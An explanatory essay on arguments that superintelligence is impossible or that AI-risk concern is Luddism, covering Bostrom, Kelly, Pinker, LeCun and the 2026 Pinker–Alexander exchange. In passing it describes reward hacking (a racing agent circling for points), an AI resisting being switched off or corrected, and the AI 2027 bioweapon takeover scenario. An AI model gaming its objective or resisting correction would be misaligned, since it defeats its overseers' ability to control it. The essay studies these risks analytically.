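# Denials that superintelligence is possible, and the charge that AI safety is Luddism

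## What superintelligence means and what its deniers deny

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every important intellectual field. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a public controversy in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking and other scientists warned of machines that could out-invent researchers and out-manipulate leaders. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recounts. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that US senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence at the start of December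 2026.

Many well-known scientists, executives and officials reject the warnings, mostly in one of two ways. Some say that such a machine is impossible or too far off to matter, or that the idea makes no sense. Others call the people giving the warnings alarmists, frauds or Luddites, a name taken from the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

Twelve people come up often in this dispute. Russell, Tegmark and Alexander take the danger seriously. The other nine have each dismissed some part of it, though not always the same part. Most of the twelve have money, a career or a reputation that depends to some degree on who is right.

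| Person | Profession | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley | Founded a research centre on keeping AI under human control |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist at MIT | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk |
| Scott Alexander | Psychiatrist and blogger | Co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence |
| Robert Atkinson | Policy analyst | Founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology firms |
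| Oren Etzioni | Computer scientist | Formerly ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle; has founded AI companies |
| Steven Pinker | Cognitive psychologist at Harvard | Writes books arguing that life has grown safer and richer |
| Yann LeCun | Computer scientist, a pioneer of deep learning | Long Meta's chief AI scientist; left to start a company that builds an alternative to language models |
| Kevin Kelly | Writer, founding editor of *Wired* | Has championed new technology for decades |
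| François Chollet | AI researcher | Designed ARC, a test of abstract reasoning; co-founded a lab with its own approach to general AI |
| Cal Newport | Computer scientist at Georgetown | Writes books and journalism on technology and attention |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Sells the chips that run most large AI models |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | Became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 |

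### Definitions

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first lasting definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He argued that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo reprints the passage with that condition, but other retellings, including *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), omit it, even though much of the later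 dispute is about whether the condition would hold.

Bostrom replaced Good's word with "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from scientific creativity to social skills. He left open what it consists of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a conversation in real time with "the scientific community". His 2014 book, which Brookings quotes, changed the definition to a system that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest".

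Breadth separates a superintelligence from a machine that is superhuman at one task. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) places systems on a grid by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. In the version reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish reach the top level of performance, but only in the narrow column. The general column at that level is marked "not yet achieved".

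The models of 2026 are harder to classify than a chess program. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that AI has constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and drafted patches for them. The report considers current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough.

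Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means a system that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work at human level. Definitions vary, and a system could meet one but not another. Genewein and colleagues set the level at that of the median person on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes the last two in its collection of rival definitions.

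Definitions of superintelligence also set different standards. Bostrom's requires a machine to outperform the best individual minds. Genewein and colleagues describe one that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A sceptic could reasonably expect a machine to meet Bostrom's standard but doubt that one will meet the higher standard.

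Rejecting the term AGI doesn't make someone a denier of superhuman machines. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), call AGI a flawed concept and ask whether even humans are general. They propose instead an intelligence that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do", which is close to superintelligence.

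In September 2026 "superintelligence" gained a second, official meaning in the United States, when an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all AI. Giella reports that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. An ordinary spam filter would seem to qualify. An official who announces progress in "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean something that Bostrom would not call superintelligence.

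### The case for risk in four premises

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states Bostrom's strong conclusion that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. A more modest version of the argument needs four premises.

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. They may build it soon enough for preparation now to matter.
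3. Its goals may differ from theirs.
4. If the goals differ, people might be unable to correct it.

If all four hold, there is some chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Writers on the subject call that chance existential risk from AI.

The main support for the first premise is that brains are physical, and nobody has found a reason why they should be the most intelligent physical things possible. Genewein and colleagues add that software has advantages brains lack, because people can copy a program exactly, including its memories, run it faster on better hardware, and pool what many copies have learned. They think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, although physics and complexity theory limit any machine.

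The second premise compares how long it will take to build superintelligence with how long it will take to learn to make it safe. Yampolskiy (2021) points out in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the safety work may take longer. If so, there is no time to spare even if superintelligence is far off.

Brookings illustrates the third premise with a small example. Developers trained an agent on a racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The goal they specified was close to what they wanted but not the same. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so more intelligence would not by itself correct the mistake.

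The fourth premise rests on instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. The usual example is staying switched on, since a machine cannot finish its task while it is off. Good's condition was that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, and the fourth premise puts that docility in doubt.

Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, as objecting that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of ifs, any of which can fail. Shermer is right about the structure. The probability of the whole is the probability of the first premise, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If, for illustration, each of the four steps has even odds, the product is one in sixteen, about 6%. If three stay at even odds, the fourth has to be below 0.8% for the product to fall below one in a thousand. So a critic who wants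 to dismiss the risk, and not merely lower the estimate, has to show that at least one premise is very improbable or that several are fairly improbable. The product also covers only the accidental route to disaster. As Yampolskiy stresses, somebody might build a malevolent system on purpose, which would require no mistake about goals.

### Which premise each dismissal attacks

Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* catalogued denials in 2019, and Yampolskiy later sorted about three dozen objections into six groups. Most of them dispute one premise or another.

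Kelly rejects the first premise by claiming that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, since nobody can build what a meaningless phrase describes. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, left the first premise alone and disputed the second when he compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. People who argue that self-improving AI would soon stall are usually disputing the second premise too, since a stall would lengthen the wait. Pinker and LeCun dispute the third when they say that machines will have no urge to dominate unless somebody builds one in. People who say "We can always just switch it off" dispute the fourth, as does Pinker when he trusts the safety culture of advanced societies.

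Any one of these objections would be enough if it were correct, but they do not form a shared position. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible does not need to argue that it would be harmless, except as a fallback.

The charge of Luddism does not belong on the list, because it is about the people who believe the four premises rather than the premises themselves. Etzioni likened the fear of killer robots to the fear that made weavers attack mechanical looms, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that he called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Yampolskiy collected dozens of other labels, including "technopanic" and "mental masturbation". Even if every label fit, the premises would be just as likely to be true.

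Russell suspects AI researchers of tribalism, and Yampolskiy points to their salaries and stock options, but these suspicions don't refute the researchers' objections either. Someone who accepted a premise only on a speaker's word has reason to trust that word less on learning that the speaker profits from it, but should then look at the argument.

### Three senses of "impossible"

People who call superintelligence impossible may mean that logic or physics rules it out, that present methods cannot reach it, or that it will not arrive by a stated date, such as 2040. Yampolskiy's list has an entry for each: "Superintelligence is Impossible", "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" and "Too Far".

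If physics forbids a machine, no method will ever build it, but the failure of current methods does not show that physics forbids it. Only a proof or a law of nature could show that superintelligence can never exist. Claims about current methods no longer apply once those methods change. Brookings cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. That was evidence about the approaches of early 2025, and a respondent could have given that answer and still expected a new method within five years.

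Optimists have a poor record with dated forecasts, which are the easiest to check. Irving John Good predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would come within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Both dates have passed. Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, which leaves until about 2033. The missed dates are evidence that the forecasters misjudged the timing, not that such a machine is impossible. Bostrom also pointed out that knowing something is physically feasible does not tell anyone when it will happen.

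Only the first sense of the denial contradicts the first premise. The denial that superintelligence will arrive before a certain date contradicts the second premise if that date is late enough for safety work to wait. The claim that present methods won't produce superintelligence contradicts neither premise unless it comes with a reason to think that better methods will take a long time to develop.

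Even specialists conflate the senses. A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". This combines a prediction about timing with a claim about what physics allows. Russell, who quotes the sentence, found no argument or evidence for it in the report.

People can argue about whether superintelligence is possible because they mean different things by "possible". In an invented example, a reporter asks Dana, who manages a hospital, and Omar, who teaches physics, whether a machine could do every job in the hospital better than the staff. Dana says it is impossible, because she has seen the products on sale and nothing she could buy under her ten-year plan will come close. Omar says it is possible, because doctors consist of atoms and no law of nature restricts medicine to them. Dana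 thinks he is promising her a product, while he thinks she is denying physics. The reporter writes that experts are split on whether superintelligence can exist, although Dana and Omar don't disagree about any fact.

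## The argument that intelligence is not a single quantity

Anyone who says that a machine could be smarter than people assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Kelly, Pinker and LeCun dispute this in different ways. Kelly and Pinker conclude that superintelligence is a confused idea, and that the case for risk therefore fails at its first premise, before any engineering questions arise. LeCun draws a milder conclusion.

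### Kelly's five heresies

Kelly (2017) wrote *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* to answer the question audiences asked him most often, whether AI would outgrow humanity and wipe it out. He offers five "heresies" against the view that it would. The central one is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and he argues for it in four steps.

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and each varies on its own scale.
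2. Nobody has a measure that combines them.
3. Different minds lead on different kinds.
4. Every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can lead on all of them.

The kinds of thinking he lists include deduction, spatial logic, emotional intelligence, and short-term and long-term memory. To show that no common measure exists, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. The squirrel is his example of a mind that outperforms others at one ability, since it can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. He illustrates the trade-offs with the Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. He adds that after two centuries of industry no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

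The first three steps are hard to dispute, and they show that no unique ranking of all minds exists. But they don't make "smarter than humans" meaningless. Kelly himself predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which has to mean something before it can be true or false. At the end of the essay he puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero and compares it to an asteroid strike, but a meaningless phrase couldn't have a probability. He believes such a machine is very unlikely, and for that he depends on the fourth step.

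His other heresies bear less directly on the question. He denies that human minds are general-purpose, as LeCun later did. He also argues that only something very similar to brain tissue could think much like a person at a useful speed, because the theorem that all computers are equivalent assumes unlimited time and memory. That may be so, but a superintelligence wouldn't need to think like a person, and Kelly himself calls the alienness of machine thought its "chief asset".

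He also points out that no physical quantity is known to be infinite, and asks why people couldn't already be at maximum intelligence. The question is fair, but he gives no reason to think they are. The case for risk requires only that intelligence can exceed the human level, not that it can be infinite.

In his last heresy, Kelly rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that cells take days or months to respond to an experiment however clever the experimenter is, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Pinker makes much the same point.

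*Princeton CITP's Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on a university blog, found Kelly's case unconvincing and called it "almost certain" that machine intelligence would eventually surpass human intelligence. Kelly agreed with the people he was criticising that engineers should work out how to give AI good values, but he objected to letting a danger he thought unlikely guide science and policy as a whole.

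### Five abilities and three machines

To see what follows if intelligence has many dimensions, suppose testers score a skilled person and three AI systems from 0 to 100 on five abilities.

| Ability | Person | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 70 | 95 | 50 |
| Recall | 40 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Hacking | 60 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 65 | 70 | 30 |
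| Manual skill | 80 | 85 | 20 | 10 |
| Plain average | 60 | 75 | 72 | 56 |

System A beats the person on all five abilities, so it comes out ahead however much weight anyone gives to mathematics, persuasion or any of the others. The abilities also do not need a common unit, because A would still win each row if testers rescaled the scores, as long as higher scores stayed higher. "Smarter than this person" therefore has a clear meaning here, even though intelligence has five dimensions and no single measure.

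System B is the case Kelly has in mind. With equal weights, it beats the person by 72 to 60. If manual skill counts for half and the other four abilities share the rest equally, the person wins by 67.5 to 52.5. The two tie when manual skill counts for exactly a third. Whether B is smarter than the person therefore depends on the weights, and no fact about minds determines which weights to use.

Kelly therefore needs a reason to think that nobody can build anything like system A, and he points to trade-offs. But trade-offs constrain a designer only when the budget is fixed. A designer with 300 points, the person's total, can raise one score only by lowering another. System A has 375 points, so all five of its scores can be higher than the person's. The human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal, but a data centre has neither limit.

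Kelly also judges general-purpose systems against specialised ones, whereas Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with the best human minds. If Kelly is right that a general system can't outperform specialised ones, a dedicated chess program will beat a general AI at chess, but it doesn't follow that a person will. A general system can also use the chess program, much as Kelly expects engineers to combine different kinds of thinking into "societies of mind".

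The models of 2026 look more like B than like A, but a machine can be dangerous without resembling A.

System C scores lower than the person on three of the five abilities and on the unweighted average. Yet if C and the person fought over a computer network, the result would depend mostly on hacking and on recall of a great deal of code, and C would probably win. How much each ability matters in a conflict depends on the situation, not on anyone's theory of intelligence. If winning required walking into a building and pulling out a cable, the person would beat both B and C. But a system that is weak at one thing can sometimes get help with it, for example by paying or persuading someone to do its manual work.

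Russell replies to Kelly with the example of chimpanzees. If "smarter than humans" were meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than chimpanzees" would be meaningless for the same reason, and chimpanzees would have nothing to fear from people. But people have destroyed much of their habitat and decide whether the rest survives. People have this power even though they don't outperform chimpanzees on every dimension. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did.

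However, the comparison shows less about individual brainpower than it seems to. A lone person without tools would be no great threat to a troop of chimpanzees. People prevailed because they could talk, cooperate in large numbers and pass down knowledge for thousands of years. Kelly could say this supports his view that intelligence is only one factor in progress. But AI systems can also cooperate and draw on accumulated knowledge. They start with much of what people have written down, and every copy of a system has whatever the original learned.

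### LeCun, Hassabis and general intelligence

In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called artificial general intelligence "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun* quotes him as saying more bluntly that the concept "makes no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and humans are "super specialized".

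Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that every practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree. This is the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But he thought brains were still "extremely general". He argued that a system with the right architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he regarded both brains and large AI models as approximations of such a system.

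LeCun and his co-authors returned to the point in their paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence, writing that even under ideal conditions the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. The Decoder quotes the passage in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

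A short calculation supports them. A task with sixty yes-or-no inputs has 2⁶⁰, or roughly 10¹⁸, possible input combinations. If the answer is also yes or no, a rule for the task must give an answer for every combination, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ possible rules. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, it can be in at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states. Even if each state produced a different rule, the share of all rules the brain could follow would be too small to write out as a decimal.

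But nearly all the rules the brain misses are random lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. Hassabis can accept the calculation and still call the brain general, because he means that it can learn a very wide range of the problems that do have a pattern. Hassabis's own argument depends heavily on the brain having "enough time". A person with a pencil could in principle multiply two numbers of a million digits each, but that is little evidence of how good people are at arithmetic. The two men mostly disagree about what "general" should mean.

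Neither Kelly nor LeCun thinks that machines will stop at the human level. LeCun proposes machines that exceed people, and his premise counts against Kelly's suggestion that people may be at the maximum. If evolution fitted the human mind to survival on the savannah, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that mind were also the best possible one for proving theorems or designing computer chips.

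### Pinker's mechanism and Aaronson's Einstein

Pinker goes further than Kelly by saying what he thinks intelligence is. In June 2022 Alexander was arguing with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about whether larger versions of the language model GPT-3 would stop making silly mistakes. Pinker wrote an essay about the dispute, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it with his own reply and Pinker's rejoinder in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

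In the essay, Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". The goal matters because the same basketball strategy is intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, and the environment matters because a strategy can work under professional rules and fail under college rules. He inferred that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that people would get "just better and better gadgets" instead of a superintelligence. He thought most accounts of AGI were either circular or mystical.

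The definition is a good one, but it doesn't imply that there are many kinds of intelligence. One mechanism may serve many goals in many environments, just as one car can reach thousands of towns, and it makes sense to ask how many it serves and how well.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a normative model of general intelligence in 2007, although Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever outlined one. Their measure adds up an agent's expected success in every environment that a computer program could generate. An environment whose shortest program is *K* bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of −*K*, so simpler environments count for more. The measure is neither circular nor mystical, though nobody can calculate the total exactly, and a critic can object to these weights as to any others.

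Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave an example. His example was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what physicists knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added thousands of sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all talking to each other. Aaronson thought that almost anyone would call these systems superintelligent, and that such systems could exist in principle if minds are computations. Whether anyone can build something comparable is then a question of engineering rather than philosophy.

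Pinker raised three objections in his rejoinder. The first was that the AI of the day wasn't heading towards a simulated Einstein, which is true but doesn't affect what is possible. The second was that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", because Einstein was wrong about parts of quantum physics and his proposal for world government was hardly practical. Pinker said that thinking faster would only have let Einstein make the same mistakes sooner. The third was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would barely help anyone find the right one.

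Aaronson saw a "switcheroo" in the last objection, and he seems right, because his imaginary AI was already as good as Einstein at skipping hopeless theories before he sped it up. The point about Einstein's blunders is stronger, since it shows that a faster copy of one genius would be better at some things than others. But Aaronson's example included many different people, who would cover many of each other's gaps.

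Pinker's strongest argument was that science has to wait for evidence. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a rate limited by the physical world, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold "would not speed up science a thousandfold". Suppose a research project takes ten years, five of thinking and five of waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, the project still takes five years and two days. A superintelligence would also have to wait for experiments, so it could not cure ageing in an afternoon.

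However, the limit varies a great deal between fields. Mathematicians don't need a particle accelerator, and people who search software for security flaws can run their experiments on the computer they already use. Genewein and colleagues' examples of what AI has already done come from these two fields, where researchers spend very little time waiting for physical processes.

### The exchange of 2026

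Aaronson hosted a second round in July 2022. Alexander and others had cited *g*, the general factor in psychology, as evidence that general intelligence is real. In *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, Pinker defended *g* as a measure of differences between people but called it "completely irrelevant to AI".

The argument resumed four years later and was more hostile. On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate at any time and place.

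Six days later Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined to debate. He wrote that debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers and reduces a complex issue to two sides. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and denied ever having called Alexander names, but he still found most doomsday scenarios preposterous. The first of his four arguments against them was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argued that an intelligent system is instead a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

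Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had proposed one because California doesn't allow duels. He called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and held Pinker's past predictions about language models against him. On intelligence, he argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He said his case required "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

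In the table, a later model beats an earlier one on nearly every row, so nobody has to choose weights to say which is smarter. This part of Alexander's argument is sound, and it answers the claim that the comparison is meaningless. The step from GPT-9 to people is less secure, because a series can rise forever without passing a given mark. The series 20, 30, 35, 37.5 and so on, for example, never gets beyond 40. Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point, including just below the human level. Pinker's first argument doesn't provide one either, since showing that a mechanism has limits doesn't show that they lie below ours.

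Pinker's phrase "perfect omniscience" does not describe what most of his opponents defend. A system could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence while knowing only a tiny part of what there is to know.

On 23 November, Pinker (2026) replied with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with the scene from *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, gives Pinker a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism but deducts half of it for the essay's length. Robbins's Rand asks of Alexander's machine, "Smarter at what?" She also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban.

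Pinker discussed the subject again on Michael Shermer's podcast on 27 November. Shermer's summary in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026) lists the meaning of "superintelligence" among the topics.

### Does a general factor settle it?

Alexander made one more argument in his October letter, this time about the factor *g*. When psychologists give many people a range of mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and *g* is a statistical summary of that pattern. Pinker accepts *g* for people, so Alexander asked whether it might hold for other minds too. He reported that researchers had found something like it in rats, that Reader, Hager and Laland had found it in primates, and that MacLean and colleagues had extended something similar to birds. He wrote that all of these studies confirm a general factor of cognition across animal species.

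The primate study supports Alexander's argument. Simon Reader and his colleagues compared 62 species by how often scientists had reported each of them innovating, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. After the researchers adjusted for confounding factors, species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the rest. The researchers compared whole species, whereas *g* in people or rats describes differences between individuals of one species. That helps Alexander, because Pinker had objected that *g* covers only the narrow range within which people differ.

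He overstates what Evan MacLean and his colleagues found. They tested 36 species, including some birds, on two self-control tasks, one of which required reaching around a transparent cylinder for food instead of straight at it. Species with larger brains did better, but two tests of self-control can't show whether many different abilities share a common factor.

Alexander compares successive AI models and observes that those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without being trained for those skills in particular. This is probably because each generation gets more computation and data, which help with many tasks at once. In 2022, Pinker compared *g* to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison is apt but does little to support his argument, because horsepower helps a buyer judge which of two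 trucks can pull a heavier load, even if the buyer doesn't understand the engine.

Even so, correlated abilities don't show what Alexander needs. Suppose three generations of a model score 40, 70 and 95 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in manual skill. The two abilities correlate almost perfectly, and a statistician would find a strong general factor. Yet the last model scores far above the person in the table in mathematics (95 to 60) and far below in manual skill (15 to 80). A general factor describes how abilities rise together within a group. It doesn't show how high each ability gets, or whether a person belongs on the same line as the models.

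Alexander's argument doesn't depend on a general factor either. If models kept improving at every ability until they passed the best people at each, they would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition even if the abilities were uncorrelated. But the correlation does count against Pinker's forecast of separate gadgets. He had asked why anyone would care whether the best autonomous driver made a good babysitter. Developers have since found that a single language model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, and that improving it for one purpose often improves it for others.

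### Order without amounts

Some critics think the problem is the word "intelligence" itself. Interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), the philosopher Tim Crane calls intelligence an evaluative concept, like "moral" or "rational". He says people use it to judge how well someone thinks in a particular context, and that it has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. He therefore denies that a scale of intelligence could run from a bacterium up to a famous philosopher, and concludes that "there's no such thing as" Bostrom's superintelligence.

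Crane may well be right that "intelligence" is an evaluative word and doesn't name something with a hidden nature to discover. "A good hotel" is an evaluative phrase too, but a hotel that is cleaner, quieter, cheaper and closer to the station than another is the better hotel for almost anyone. Bostrom's definition makes the same kind of comparison, field by field. Someone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can ask instead whether a machine could outdo the best people at proving theorems, finding security flaws, running companies and winning arguments. Crane also counts skill with people as a kind of intelligence, and a machine could be better or worse than people at that too.

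In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a true quantity has amounts that add up, as lengths do, and that psychologists had never established this for the things they measure. An IQ score ranks a person against other people. A score of 140 doesn't indicate twice as much intelligence as a score of 70, since nobody has defined what "twice" would mean. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. The step from topaz to corundum roughly doubles the hardness, while the next step, from corundum to diamond, roughly quadruples it.

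This is a serious problem for some forecasts. Brock quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it. He also cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then forecast AGI by extending the line. If the steps on the scale have no fixed size, a straight line on the chart may only reflect how someone spaced them. Forecasters do better to predict particular abilities that can be measured in natural units, such as the length in hours of the tasks a model can complete.

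Things can be ranked without measuring how much they differ. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, and people knew that diamond scratches all the others on it long before anyone could measure how much harder it was. The claim that a machine would beat the best people in nearly every field is also a ranking, so it doesn't require a measure of how much more intelligent the machine would be.

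The critics have a strong case that no mind could know everything and be the best possible at every task. Any real machine will have finite resources, will be worse at some tasks than a machine built only for them, and will have to wait for the results of experiments. But a machine with these limits could still be better than people at everything they do, or could defeat them while still being worse at some things. To use the argument against the first premise, a critic would have to name an ability that matters and explain why machines will always be worse than people at it.

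## Arguments that mathematics or physics rules it out

A few critics go further than Kelly or Pinker. They argue from theorems or the physics of computing that machines can never match the human mind, or that nobody could ever build one that does. If any of them is right, the first premise of the case for risk is false.

Some people deny that superintelligence is possible without giving a reason. In 2016, for example, the AI100 panel wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. The panel's remark is one sentence in a report about life in 2030, and the panel may only have wanted to distinguish real AI from AI in films. The remark is too vague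 to test against any existing machine.

Russell added that people who think the risk negligible haven't even tried to explain why nobody will ever develop superintelligence. But J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose had tried decades earlier to prove that no machine can equal a mind, and others have since offered their own arguments.

### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, exact enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

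Gödel gave every formula and proof in a formal system a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He could then write an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system did prove G, it could confirm by arithmetic that the proof exists, and so it would also prove that G is false. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and since that is what G amounts to, G is true. Gödel also showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

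Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, drew a conclusion about minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). His argument runs as follows.

1. Any machine that produces mathematical truths by fixed rules is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, it has a sentence G that the machine can't prove.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. So the person's mind is not equivalent to that machine, or to any other.

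Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical understanding involves something no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in undiscovered physics. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that it arises from quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while nerve cells take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated a much longer time, though still less than a thousandth of a second.

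The third step is the weak one. A person can see that G is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a simple set of axioms, but a formal system equivalent to Lucas's whole mind would be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it contained a contradiction. A person can still prove that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove that too.

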